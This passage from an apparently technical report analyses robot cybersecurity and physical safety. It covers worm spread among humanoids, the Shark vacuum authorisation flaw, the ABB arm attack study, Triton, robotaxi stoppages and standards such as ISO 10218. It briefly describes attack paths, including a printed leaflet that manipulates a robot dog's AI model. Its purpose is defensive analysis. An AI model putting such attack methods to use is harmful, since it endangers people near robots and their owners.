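Most sites have fewer robots than that. Ten humanoids in a warehouse of 5,000 square metres have 500 square metres each and, on average, well under one neighbour within 10 metres. Disabling Bluetooth on half the robots, or using equal numbers of two models with unrelated software, doubles the required density to one robot per 35 square metres. The required density falls with the square of the radio range. At 70 metres, the range given for the radio in HOBOT's window cleaner, one robot per 3,400 square metres is enough. Walls and shelves shorten the range, and on a small site the threshold is only a rough guide.

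Movement changes the result much more. A humanoid that walks at half a metre per second with a range of 10 metres sweeps a strip 20 metres wide, or 10 square metres every second. It would cover the 5,000-square-metre warehouse in a little over eight minutes if it never crossed its own path. Within a shift, it would probably come within range of all nine others several times. Being below the percolation threshold then no longer prevents spread, which depends instead on whether each contact lasts long enough for transmission.

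At that speed, a walking robot stays in range of a stationary one for at most 40 seconds. The takeover that Qiao watched took about a minute, though that was a different attack, carried out by a person. If an infection takes longer to spread than two robots take to pass each other, most infections will happen where robots stop next to each other, such as in charging stations, repair bays and storage rooms. Spacing the chargers further apart, or turning off the robots' Bluetooth while they charge, could then prevent more infections than restricting their routes.

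AHA! points out that, unlike in human disease, the intruder can choose the contacts. Someone who controls a robot can walk it towards others until they come within range. An average contact rate and the threshold for stationary robots then both underestimate the danger. People can also spread an infection unintentionally. A robot taken to a trade fair, a rental depot or a repair centre may meet many robots of the same model, then return to a site with no network connection to any of them.

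### A comparison with smart lamps

Ronen and colleagues (2016), in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, applied the percolation threshold to Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate with each other over ZigBee, a short-range radio system. They found that one lamp could install altered software on its neighbours, partly because the lamps all used the same key to recognise genuine updates. They confirmed the infection on real lamps but only calculated how it would spread through a city. They estimated that in an area the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometres, the infection would die out with fewer than roughly 15,000 randomly placed lamps and could spread everywhere with more.

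The estimate corresponds to one lamp per 7,000 square metres and a range of about 100 metres. Darknavy's researchers believe Unitree has sold 50,000 G1s. If all of them were in Paris, there would be one per 2,100 square metres. With a range of 10 metres, each robot would have 0.15 neighbours on average, and an infection would hardly spread beyond the building where it started. With a range of 70 metres, each would have about seven neighbours, which is well above the threshold.

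Robots can walk, unlike lamps, but they are much rarer, and the G1s are scattered over the world, so a chain of Bluetooth jumps across a city is unlikely for now. However, universities and research laboratories often keep several in one room. Ten robots in a laboratory of 300 square metres have 30 square metres each, which is more than twice the threshold density. Infection is therefore mostly a risk at particular sites, and the risk will grow if humanoids become as common as their makers hope.

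### The Shark vacuums

Density and range matter little when all robots connect to the same server. In 2026, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that an attacker could use a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to command others. The maker's cloud, which runs on Amazon's servers, checked that a message came from a genuine vacuum but not whether that vacuum was allowed to control the one it addressed. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who called it "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

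Tokay0 tested the flaw only on vacuums he had bought. Using a certificate from one, he gained control of another model and watched through its camera as it drove around. To estimate how many more might be affected, he observed one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that he counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) belonged to vacuums that sent a type of reply he took as a sign that they could run remote commands. He did not try to control them, so the figure measures apparent exposure, not successful attacks. He thought the true number was probably higher.

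To exploit the flaw, an attacker first needed physical access to one suitable vacuum, and a certificate worked only within its own cloud region. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (2026) describes the need for physical access as a significant barrier. It would keep out casual intruders, but a determined one could buy a vacuum in a shop and then reach homes hundreds of kilometres away.

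Some newer vacuums, including the one tokay0 took over, had certificates with the correct restrictions. He suspects that SharkNinja, the maker, corrected the certificates for new machines and left the old ones unchanged. The newer vacuum could not command others, but it obeyed a command sent with an older vacuum's certificate. Even if its owner had bought the latest model, kept it updated and put it on a separate network, an attacker could still have used a stranger's older vacuum to control it. Amazon offers an audit tool that detects certificates with overly broad permissions and rates the problem as critical.

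Tokay0 had sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March. SharkNinja had still not fixed the flaw when he published it in July, and he dates the fix to 20 July. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) quotes SharkNinja as saying that it had "completely addressed" the problem. SharkNinja made the fix in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

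An attacker could reach every affected DJI vacuum in the region in one step, so they would not have needed a worm, whose chain of infections could die out. The Hookii mowers' shared credentials allowed similar access. In both cases, a home firewall would have shown only the robot's usual connection to its maker.

### The same defect behind every firewall

Unlike the Shark flaw, some common-cause faults cause harm without an attacker, when a robot meets conditions its designers did not foresee. For example, a maker's update might contain an error in the software that estimates the slope of a floor. The update would have a valid signature, and each owner's firewall would let it in because the owner wants updates. Robots in a hospital in Lyon and a warehouse in Osaka would then have the same error.

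Reliability engineers describe such dependence with a factor β, the share of a machine's failures that come from a cause common to all machines of its kind. Suppose each of ten robots has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If 5% of failures have a common cause that stops all ten at once, the chance is about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. A company that works every day should expect to lose all ten on the same day about once in five and a half years. The average number of failures per robot is the same in both cases, but a spare robot of the same model doesn't help when a common cause stops them all.

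The trigger determines how close together the failures occur. A date-handling error can stop every robot in the same minute. Failures triggered by a wet ramp will be spread over weeks and look unrelated, and each owner may blame the local floor. The maker is better placed to recognise the pattern if owners report failures or the robots send status data.

Robots with very different bodies can also share a flaw because their firmware has a common origin. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Spanish agency's record of one of the UniPwn flaws, states that the firmware of all Unitree models comes from the same codebase, with one main branch for the humanoid G1 and another for the four-legged Go2. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of flaws, describes a weakness in how Unitree encrypts firmware updates, which appeared to affect all of the company's current products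 in February 2026. Someone could alter an update and a robot might accept it, but at that time there was no publicly documented way to do this without the owner's knowledge.

Robots may also share an AI model. Training a neural network sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and every robot that uses the model normally receives an identical copy. If the model mistakes a person in a reflective jacket for a piece of equipment, it will tend to do so wherever someone wears such a jacket. A firewall between the robots does not prevent this, because the error is already in each copy. The robots' behaviour will not match exactly, because the camera angle and light differ and some models choose among possible movements partly at random. Further training for a particular customer may remove the error or leave it untouched.

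The same applies to deliberate manipulation. If VicOne's printed leaflet works reliably against the robot dog's model, someone could reprint it and use it against any robot with the same weights. An attacker could prepare such a leaflet using their own copy of the robot, without connecting to the target.

### Repair through the same central control

A maker that controls its robots through central servers can correct a fault there for every customer at once. SharkNinja protected its vacuums by changing permissions on its servers, and Unitree added a server check that blocked UniBLEed's demonstrated route even for robots with old firmware. New firmware helps only the robots that install it, and a flaw in a radio chip may remain until the owner replaces the machine.

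SharkNinja took more than four months after receiving the details to deliver its remedy, although owners did not have to do anything. How quickly a fault can be corrected also depends on whether the robot can still accept updates. Makris warned that an intruder who used UniPwn could block new firmware without the owner noticing. A faulty update that stops the robot from starting would have much the same effect, and a technician would have to visit each machine.

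A maker can reduce the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Suppose an update has a fault that makes one robot in a thousand fail per working day. A company that tests the update on a single robot for a day has a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault. A maker that first sends it to 1,000 robots has a 63% chance of seeing the fault within a day and a 95% chance within three. If the maker sends it to 100,000 robots immediately, it will learn of the fault sooner, but about 100 customers' robots will fail on the first day.

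An owner who waits a week before installing new functions or new model weights benefits from other people's failures in the same way. If the maker releases security updates separately, the owner can still install them at once. For work that must not stop, the company also needs a fallback that does not use the same software, such as another maker's robot.

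## Physical harm that a network boundary does not stop

A robot can still break the arm of the person next to it even if its network boundary is perfect and it shares no defect with any other robot. The confinement claim therefore needs its fourth premise, that whatever the robot can still do inside the boundary is tolerable. Whether that is true depends largely on the robot's mass, speed, height and battery, which disconnecting it from the network does not change.

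### The energy of a blow and a fall

A body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². If its centre of mass drops by a height *h*, gravity releases energy *mgh*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. Round figures are enough to compare robots. Suppose a small humanoid weighs 35 kilograms, stands 1.3 metres tall and walks at 2 metres per second, and that its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres when it falls.

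The energy of an arm is harder to calculate, because its base stands still while its tip moves fast. If the moving part is roughly a uniform beam turning about one end, it has the same energy as a third of its mass moving at the speed of the tip. A small arm with 60 kilograms of moving parts and a 6-kilogram load at its tip then has the same energy as 26 kilograms moving at that speed. For a large arm with 300 kilograms of moving parts and a 150-kilogram load, the equivalent mass is 250 kilograms.

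| Movement | Mass that counts | Speed or drop | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small humanoid walks into someone | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 70 joules |
| Small humanoid falls over | 35 kg | 0.6 m | 206 joules |
| Small arm swings | 26 kg | 2 m/s | 52 joules |
| Small arm swings slowly | 26 kg | 0.25 m/s | 0.8 joules |
| Large arm swings | 250 kg | 2 m/s | 500 joules |

The humanoid's fall releases about three times as much energy as its kinetic energy when walking at 2 metres per second. This ratio does not depend on the robot's mass, because its kinetic energy at that speed equals the energy released by a drop of *v*²/2*g*, or 20 centimetres. If the humanoid topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *L* is its height. That is about 6 metres per second, three times its walking speed.

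The injury from a blow depends on how the force is absorbed as well as on the energy. The average force is the energy divided by the distance over which the body or the robot gives way, so 52 joules absorbed within 1 centimetre produce 5,200 newtons, and within 5 centimetres about 1,000. Padding reduces the force by increasing that distance. A sharp tool is dangerous even at low energy because it concentrates the force on a small area. An arm that slowly presses someone against a wall has almost no kinetic energy, but it can still crush them because its motors can keep increasing the force.

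The battery stores far more energy than any of these movements involves. A half-kilowatt-hour battery holds 1.8 million joules, nearly 9,000 times the energy of the small humanoid's fall. A damaged or overcharged lithium cell can heat itself until it burns, whether or not the robot is on a network. The protections are a cut-off circuit inside the battery and charging the robot away from anything that could catch fire.

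### Fences, limits and stops

The oldest protection is a fence that keeps people out of the robot's reach. It works whether an intruder, a programming error or a worn part causes the movement, as long as the fence is strong enough and nobody opens the gate while the robot is running. However, owners often want people and robots to work together, and a fence prevents that. Quarta and colleagues surveyed robot users in industry and universities. About 30% found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had customised them. Only 20 people answered, so the percentages are rough, but they are a reason to inspect the protection in place rather than rely on the manual.

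Limits on a robot's speed and force allow people to come closer to it. Because energy grows with the square of speed, slowing the small arm to an eighth of its speed cuts the energy of a blow to a sixty-fourth. A force limit guards against crushing, which can happen even at low speed. Surve and colleagues call for hard limits at the control level of humanoids, below the software that plans tasks. These limits protect against a bad decision by an AI model, but less well against an intruder who can change the motion controller's settings.

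Separation monitoring uses scanners or cameras to slow or stop the robot before a person can reach it. The required distance follows from how far both can move before the robot stands still:

distance = *v*ₚ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ᵦ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + ½*v*ᵣ*t*ᵦ

Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time the system needs to react and *t*ᵦ the time it needs to brake evenly to a halt. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 2 metres per second, and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4, the distance is 1.4 metres. If the robot moves at only 0.5 metres per second, the same brakes stop it in 0.1 seconds, and the distance falls to 0.4 metres. A real installation adds a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched arm.

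An emergency stop depends on somebody noticing the danger and pressing a button. At 2 metres per second, an arm travels a metre in the half second that a quick person might need to react, so the button is more useful for freeing someone or preventing a second blow than for preventing the first.

Quarta and colleagues also found that some makers implement the emergency stop in software, and that some teach pendants with a stop button are wireless. An intruder who can interfere with such a connection could stop the robot at will or disable the button. A switch that physically interrupts the motor circuit does not have this weakness.

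### What ISO 10218 requires

According to Quarta and colleagues, the robot safety standards in force in 2017 set requirements for stopping functions, emergency stops, pendant controls, speed, and deliberate confirmation before a stopped robot restarts. None of them required risk assessors to consider an attacker. The cybersecurity section of the 2025 edition addresses this.

For robots that share space with people, ISO published a separate technical specification in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, which sets maximum forces and pressures for each relevant part of the body. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, an unofficial guide, says this specification is now included in the second part of ISO 10218:2025, which covers integrating a robot into a workplace. It also says the new edition replaces the term "cobots", the usual name for arms that work beside people, with "collaborative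 applications". The new term is more accurate because even a slow, padded arm is dangerous when it holds a knife. Changing the tool can therefore invalidate a safety assessment even if the owner changes neither the arm nor its network.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An emergency stop on a factory arm can cut power to the motors and apply brakes that hold the arm in place. A humanoid, however, stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its posture, so cutting the power to stop it from bumping into someone may make it fall on them.

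The existing standards leave a gap here. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, a notice of a proposed standard, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. By June 2026, ISO had sent it to the responsible committee for consultation, a stage well before publication. It applies to industrial robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which implies publication around mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027.

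The standard will not cover every humanoid, even when ISO finishes it. The draft excludes robots outside industrial workplaces, robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls, and inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. It covers the robot itself, and a second part will cover installation at a particular site. A company that puts humanoids in a warehouse today has to work out much of the protection itself.

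One option is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down before the power goes off. If the small humanoid lowers itself until its centre of mass can drop only another 0.25 metres, the remaining fall releases 86 joules instead of 206. But crouching needs working sensors, motors and balance software. If the robot is stopping because one of these is faulty, it may fall anyway. An intruder who controls the balance software could also prevent the crouch.

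An independent circuit could solve part of this problem by giving the main controller a second to lower the robot, then cutting the power whether or not the robot is down. This would guarantee that the motors stop, but not that the robot lands gently, so people would still need to keep their distance. A robot 1.3 metres tall can hit someone about 1.3 metres away when it falls, and further if it reaches out, carries a crate or is moving when it loses its balance. An overhead support can prevent the fall in a repair bay, where technicians have to stand close.

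### The 2017 study of an ABB arm

Quarta and colleagues tested what physical effects an intruder could cause by taking control of a robot's computers. They used an ABB IRB 140, a six-joint arm that can carry 6 kilograms, with the widely used IRC5 controller and its teach pendant. The robot stood in a cage, and the installation cost about $75,000. After finding flaws that gave them full control of the main computer over a network, they described five kinds of attack on the robot's work.

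| Kind of attack | What the intruder changes | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Settings that govern how the motors correct their position | Inaccurate, violent or excessively forceful movements |
| Displayed state | What the operator sees on the pendant | Someone approaches a robot that is ready to move |
| Actual state | The operating mode or motor state, without the operator's knowledge | The robot moves at full speed near a person |
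| Production logic | The task program | Hidden defects in the product |
| Calibration | The reference values for the joint sensors | Erratic movements |

The researchers judged that a false display threatens only safety. The other four kinds can also damage the robot and spoil its accuracy.

They measured the effect on accuracy by halving the control-loop setting that determines how strongly the first joint's motor responds to an error in position, then having the arm move in a straight line. Its path deviated by less than 2 millimetres. An operator might not notice an error this small, but it can ruin a machined part or weaken a weld.

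Harm can therefore leave an isolated factory in its products. If a robot welds car bodies poorly, the defect leaves with the cars and may injure someone on a motorway months later. A technician who enters the wrong setting on a disconnected arm could cause the same defect, so no intruder is needed. Only an inspection that does not rely on the robot's own measurements is likely to catch it.

In the safety experiment, the researchers altered the pendant so that it showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who trusted the display could have walked up to an arm that was ready to run a program. The attack did not need to defeat the robot's safety circuit, because it misled the operator. A hard-wired lamp that lights whenever the motors have power would have exposed the false display.

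The researchers did not carry out the most destructive attack, which would have driven the robot's joints beyond their physical limits. They prepared the altered settings, checked the relevant control software and showed the settings to a technician who normally operated the robot. He confirmed that the robot would be damaged, but this is weaker evidence than a test. The researchers also examined only one model, and they warned that other makers' controllers might not have the same flaws, despite their similar design.

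The safety circuit's hardware made a large difference. On the IRB 140, a physical key switch selects manual or automatic mode, and it is connected to a relay-based safety board that users cannot reprogram. ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works beside people without a fence, had a software switch on its pendant. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but from its software they thought an intruder could change the mode without the operator's involvement. YuMi thus appeared to have the weaker switch, although a lighter and slower arm also does less damage.

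ABB fixed or mitigated the flaws after the researchers reported them. For the longer term, the researchers advised against trusting the pendant and recommended requiring the operator to confirm critical changes with a switch wired directly to the controller.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant's safety system used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric, which are computers that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety system, where they installed a malicious program now known as Triton. It gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers.

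The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment against one of the institute's programmers. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to operate normally. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them.

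Triton instead caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. According to the FBI, bugs in the program produced an anomaly, and several safety controllers detected it and put the plant into a safe state. The investigation of the shutdown then exposed the intruders. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* presents the outcome more favourably, noting that the ten-year-old system "behaved as it was supposed to". Both accounts can be true, since the controllers' checks worked, but against a faulty program. The attackers later broke into a file server at the plant to find out how the plant had responded.

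Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) reported in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the same group had also broken into a second industrial site. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller software in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that vulnerable older versions were still in use.

Sharing a network with the controller makes a safety system less independent, because an intruder who reaches the controller can then reach the system meant to stop it. The FBI therefore advises owners always to put safety systems on isolated networks, to lock safety controllers in cabinets, and never to connect the computers that program them to any other network. Other systems that need data from the safety system should receive it over a one-way link. Some safety controllers have a physical key that permits reprogramming.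 The FBI recommends that staff audit these keys and that an alarm alert operators whenever a key is in the programming position.

Cisco, which sells industrial network equipment, says in a design guide that safety devices now often share physical infrastructure with ordinary control equipment, because this costs less and improves efficiency. The guide recommends either an air gap around safety systems or a logical separation, in which configuration keeps the traffic apart. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to undo a logical separation, as happened at the Polish wind and solar farms.

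For a fenced arm, the FBI's advice is fairly easy to follow, because relays can connect the gate and the stop button to the motor circuit without any network. Separation monitoring is harder to protect because it needs a computer to process scanner data and calculate distances, and someone has to be able to update that computer. Mobile robots also have a radio link to the stop button on the wall. A sensible arrangement runs these functions on a separate processor in the robot, which accepts new software only through a local port and with a physical key. The main computer can read that processor's status but cannot change its limits.

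### What a robot does when its connection is cut

An owner who disconnects a robot during an attack changes what it does next, and the result depends on how the maker programmed it. The robot first has to notice the loss, usually because an expected message does not arrive in time. If it waits one second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres before it reacts. A shorter wait reduces this distance but makes the robot react to every brief gap in the Wi-Fi. The robot can then do one of four things:

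- **Stop where it is.** This suits a fixed arm, but a mobile robot may block a fire exit, and a humanoid needs power to remain standing.
- **Finish the current task and wait.** This avoids dropping a load halfway, but the robot will also finish a task that an intruder gave it.
- **Return to a safe place.** This clears the corridors if the robot can still find its way, though many robots may arrive at the same charger.
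- **Continue under a model that runs on the robot.** The work goes on, but nobody at a distance can see or correct it.

What a robot should do when it is disconnected depends on where it is and what it is carrying or supporting. A robot carrying a tray of cups can stop in a corridor, but one supporting a patient on the way to bed should finish the movement, as long as its own sensors still work. Before an emergency requires disconnection, the owner should test what the robot actually does by disconnecting it during a normal task, with people at a safe distance.

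### Stopped robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis provide the clearest public examples of many robots stopping at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Many of Waymo's robotaxis there stopped and blocked streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks had also failed, and said the incident showed the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff.

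Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, gives a different explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone has to stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and the answers came late. On this account, the main cause was an overloaded remote service rather than a lost connection. Waymo has an interest in how people understand the failure, but it does admit a weakness in its own service.

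A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. As a made-up example, suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 75 arrive each minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. The backlog grows as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, and each waiting car may hold up others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving them in a certain order.

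Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. The company then began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would create more difficult situations while making mobile networks, roads and staff less available.

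A second stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to a preliminary police finding reported by AP. The police did not explain the malfunction, so it is unclear whether the cars had lost a remote service or shared an onboard fault.

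The cars stopped as a precaution, some of them in the middle of fast traffic. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that had been hit from behind. The police recorded no injuries. Stopping was the wrong response for a car in a fast lane, just as cutting the power can be for a humanoid on a staircase.

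### Which barrier suits which harm

Network boundaries and physical barriers protect against different things, and for some harms an owner needs both.

| Harm | Protection at the robot or around it | Effect of a network boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Blow or crushing | Fence, speed and force limits, separation monitoring | Makes it harder for outsiders to command the movement |
| Fall | Distance, controlled crouch, support in the repair bay | The same |
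| Battery fire | Cut-off circuit, fire-resistant charging place | Makes it harder for outsiders to change charging settings |
| Defective product | Inspection with independent instruments | Protects programs and calibration from outside changes |
| Disabled safety function | Hard-wired circuits, locked cabinet, physical key | Essential if the safety system has a data connection |
| Leaked video or maps | Lens cover, removal of sensors the work does not need | Main protection while the sensors are in use |
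| Many robots stopping at once | Safe stopping places, staff who can move robots by hand | Can cause the stoppage if it cuts off a service the robots need |

A network boundary prevents only those cases of the first four harms that begin outside it. Suppose a site would have 20 dangerous movements near people each year, 2 caused by intruders and 18 by faults or mistakes. A perfect network boundary would still leave 18. A fence that prevents contact in nine cases out of ten would leave an average of 2 that lead to contact, whatever started the movement, but it would not stop a camera from sending video to a stranger.

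## New functions for the same body: programs, tools and remote operators

The fixed-function claim is that a robot built for one job can't easily be made to do another. It depends first on the assumption that a robot's body and program fix its function. The body and the program set very different limits, so the difficulty of giving a robot a new function depends on which of them has to change.

### Six changes, from a new instruction to a new body

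The table lists the changes roughly from the easiest to the hardest. An integrator is a company that builds complete robot systems for customers.

| Change | Example | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Asking a household robot for a different object | The owner, anyone else the robot obeys, an intruder, or the AI model if it misreads a scene |
| New sequence of existing skills | Combining gripping, carrying and putting down to clear a table | The owner, an intruder, or an AI model that plans tasks |
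| New program | Giving a factory arm new positions and conditions | An integrator, a trained owner, a skilled intruder, or an AI model that writes code |
| New tool | Replacing a welding torch with a gripper | Someone standing at the robot, or a robot with hands |
| New learned skill | Training a neural network to fold shirts | The maker, or others with training data and computers |
| New body | Fitting a longer arm or a set of wheels | The maker or a well-equipped workshop |

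Giving a robot a new instruction takes no technical skill if the robot responds to words or pictures. VicOne, for example, used a printed leaflet to make a robot dog switch to a fighting pose.

Beginners are also becoming able to create new sequences. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes a system that builds robot programs from reusable skills when a user asks for a task in plain language. The researchers asked people with little or no programming experience to have a robot rearrange objects, prepare a meal and feed a person in need of care. Each session lasted about 75 minutes, including the same tasks on a simpler system for comparison. The short sessions indicate that such users receive little training, but session length is not a measure of how reliable their programs are.

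Professional programmers often adapt old code. Developers at AKE Technologies, which builds production systems, can reuse code from a past project by renaming its variables and changing the movements of a robot arm, according to *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025). An intruder who controls an arm's computer can edit its existing program in the same way. Quarta and colleagues listed this among the possible attacks on an ABB arm.

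AI models can also work out a task by trial on the robot and then write a program to do it. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a model needed 72 minutes of computing and 3 minutes of robot movement to operate an air fryer for the first time, and then produced a program that did the task unattended. Building a tower of six blocks took 17 minutes of computing when the model chose every step. The finished program built a tower of seven blocks with 10 seconds of computing and 11 minutes of movement. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) similarly reports that stacking five blocks took 13.7 minutes when a model deliberated during the task and about 3 minutes with a finished program. These times exclude developing the program. The program also fails if it meets conditions it cannot handle.

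Once the program exists, the robot can run it without the model, so an owner who cuts the robot's connection to the model does not remove the new function.

Fitting a new tool normally requires someone to be physically present. A remote intruder can change a welding arm's program but cannot unbolt its torch. The physical work is getting easier because suppliers now offer modular grippers and standard connections, according to Automation World's *Why Manufacturers Are Demanding Smarter, More Adaptable Industrial Robots*. Such a gripper may take minutes to fit, while the program that uses it takes weeks, so the order in the table has exceptions. A humanoid may need no conversion, because a hand that can hold a broom may also be able to hold a kitchen knife.

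Teaching a robot a new skill usually requires training data, such as recordings of people performing the task with the robot. Some researchers avoid retraining by having a general AI model store what it learns about a task in a reusable memory. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), learning 50 simulated tasks and running 1,000 tests cost $308 with the cheapest of three models and $1,911 with the most expensive. The cheapest model passed the learning stage on 47 of the 50 tasks. The cost would be higher on real robots because their failures can cause damage.

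A new body takes manual work even if an AI system designs it. For *RoboBuilder* (2026), people spent roughly 240 hours assembling and testing 135 robots from about 13,000 pieces, or less than two hours per robot. The 3D printing took about another 106 hours. These were simple machines made largely of standard parts, and an industrial arm would take far longer.

### What the body rules out

A rigid object has six degrees of freedom, because three numbers fix its position and three more fix its orientation. An arm therefore needs at least six suitably arranged joints to hold a tool at any angle throughout its working space. A robot vacuum has only three degrees of freedom, two for its position on the floor and one for its heading, so no program can make it lift or tilt anything.

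Reach and payload vary separately. SVRC's *The 5 Robot Arm Price Tiers*, a dealer's guide, lists ABB's six-joint GoFa with a payload of 5 kilograms and a reach of 950 millimetres. KUKA's seven-joint LBR iiwa 14 can carry 14 kilograms but reaches 820 millimetres. Longer arms need stronger motors to lift the same load, because a mass *m* at a horizontal distance *d* from the shoulder exerts a torque of *mgd* on it. Five kilograms at 0.95 metres produce about 47 newton-metres, before counting the weight of the arm itself.

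To hold an object by friction between two fingers, each finger has to press with at least *mg*/2μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 2-kilogram object, this is about 20 newtons if μ is 0.5, but 98 newtons if grease lowers μ to 0.1. The larger force may crush a cardboard carton, and only a different gripper would solve that.

Software can compensate for poor sensors more easily than for weak motors. *An Accessible, Open-Source Dexterity Test* separates a hand's mechanical abilities, such as its force and freedom of movement, from its sensing and control. It cites studies in which flexible hands handled objects skilfully with little sensing and simple control. But no software can recognise a face using a camera that points at the floor.

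Mobility and battery life limit where and how long a robot can work. If a humanoid draws 250 watts to stand, walk and run its computers, a half-kilowatt-hour battery lasts two hours. Lifting takes far less energy. Raising a 10-kilogram box by one metre takes 98 joules, so the same battery holds enough energy for about 18,000 lifts. Balance also limits two-legged robots. IEEE (2025), in a report on future standards for humanoids, calls stability the critical bottleneck and the area that most urgently needs performance measures.

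### Moving a carton with three different robots

Suppose someone wants to move 4-kilogram cartons from a pallet to a table three metres away, and has a robot vacuum, a welding arm and a humanoid.

The vacuum may be able to push a carton, though it cannot lift one. If it weighs 4 kilograms and its wheels have a friction coefficient of 0.6, it can push with at most 0.6 × 4 × 9.81 ≈ 24 newtons, provided that its motors are strong enough. A carton that slides with a coefficient of 0.4 and resists with about 16 newtons would move, but one heavier than 6 kilograms would not. If the cartons were on a low trolley with a rolling resistance of 2%, the same push could in theory move 120 kilograms. A person would still have to load the trolley and lift the cartons onto the table.

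If the welding arm is a GoFa, somebody first has to replace the torch with a gripper. A 1-kilogram gripper leaves 4 kilograms of the payload for the carton. The arm can't reach both the pallet and the table, because the points it can reach are at most 1.9 metres apart. The owner can move the pallet and the table closer, or mount the arm on a mobile base. The arm then needs a program and a new safety assessment.

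The humanoid can walk to the pallet and back. If it weighs 35 kilograms and holds the 4-kilogram carton 40 centimetres in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 4 × 0.4/39 ≈ 0.04 metres. That could be nearly half the distance to the tips of its toes, so the robot has to lean back or take a step. Its controller must allow for this, but its body needs no modification if its arms are strong enough.

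In a BMW factory trial, the humanoid robot Figure 02 handled more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Hannover Messe's *Robotics Is Rolling in Money*. BMW describes ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months, but that would total more than 2,000 hours, so the robot cannot have worked full shifts throughout. The figures cover only one task, placing parts for welding, and do not show how easily the robot would have taken on another.

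Versatile robots are also slower than specialised ones. In parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour under controlled conditions, while specialised machines manage between 1,300 and nearly 3,000, according to The Robot Report (2026). A company with one steady task therefore has good reason to buy a specialised machine, whose body suits fewer other uses.

### What conventional reprogramming costs

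The oldest way to program a robot arm is to guide it by hand. *Robot programming*, an early survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that this method records a single sequence, without loops, conditions or calculations. It suits spot welding and painting, but assembly and inspection often require code that makes the robot react to what its sensors detect.

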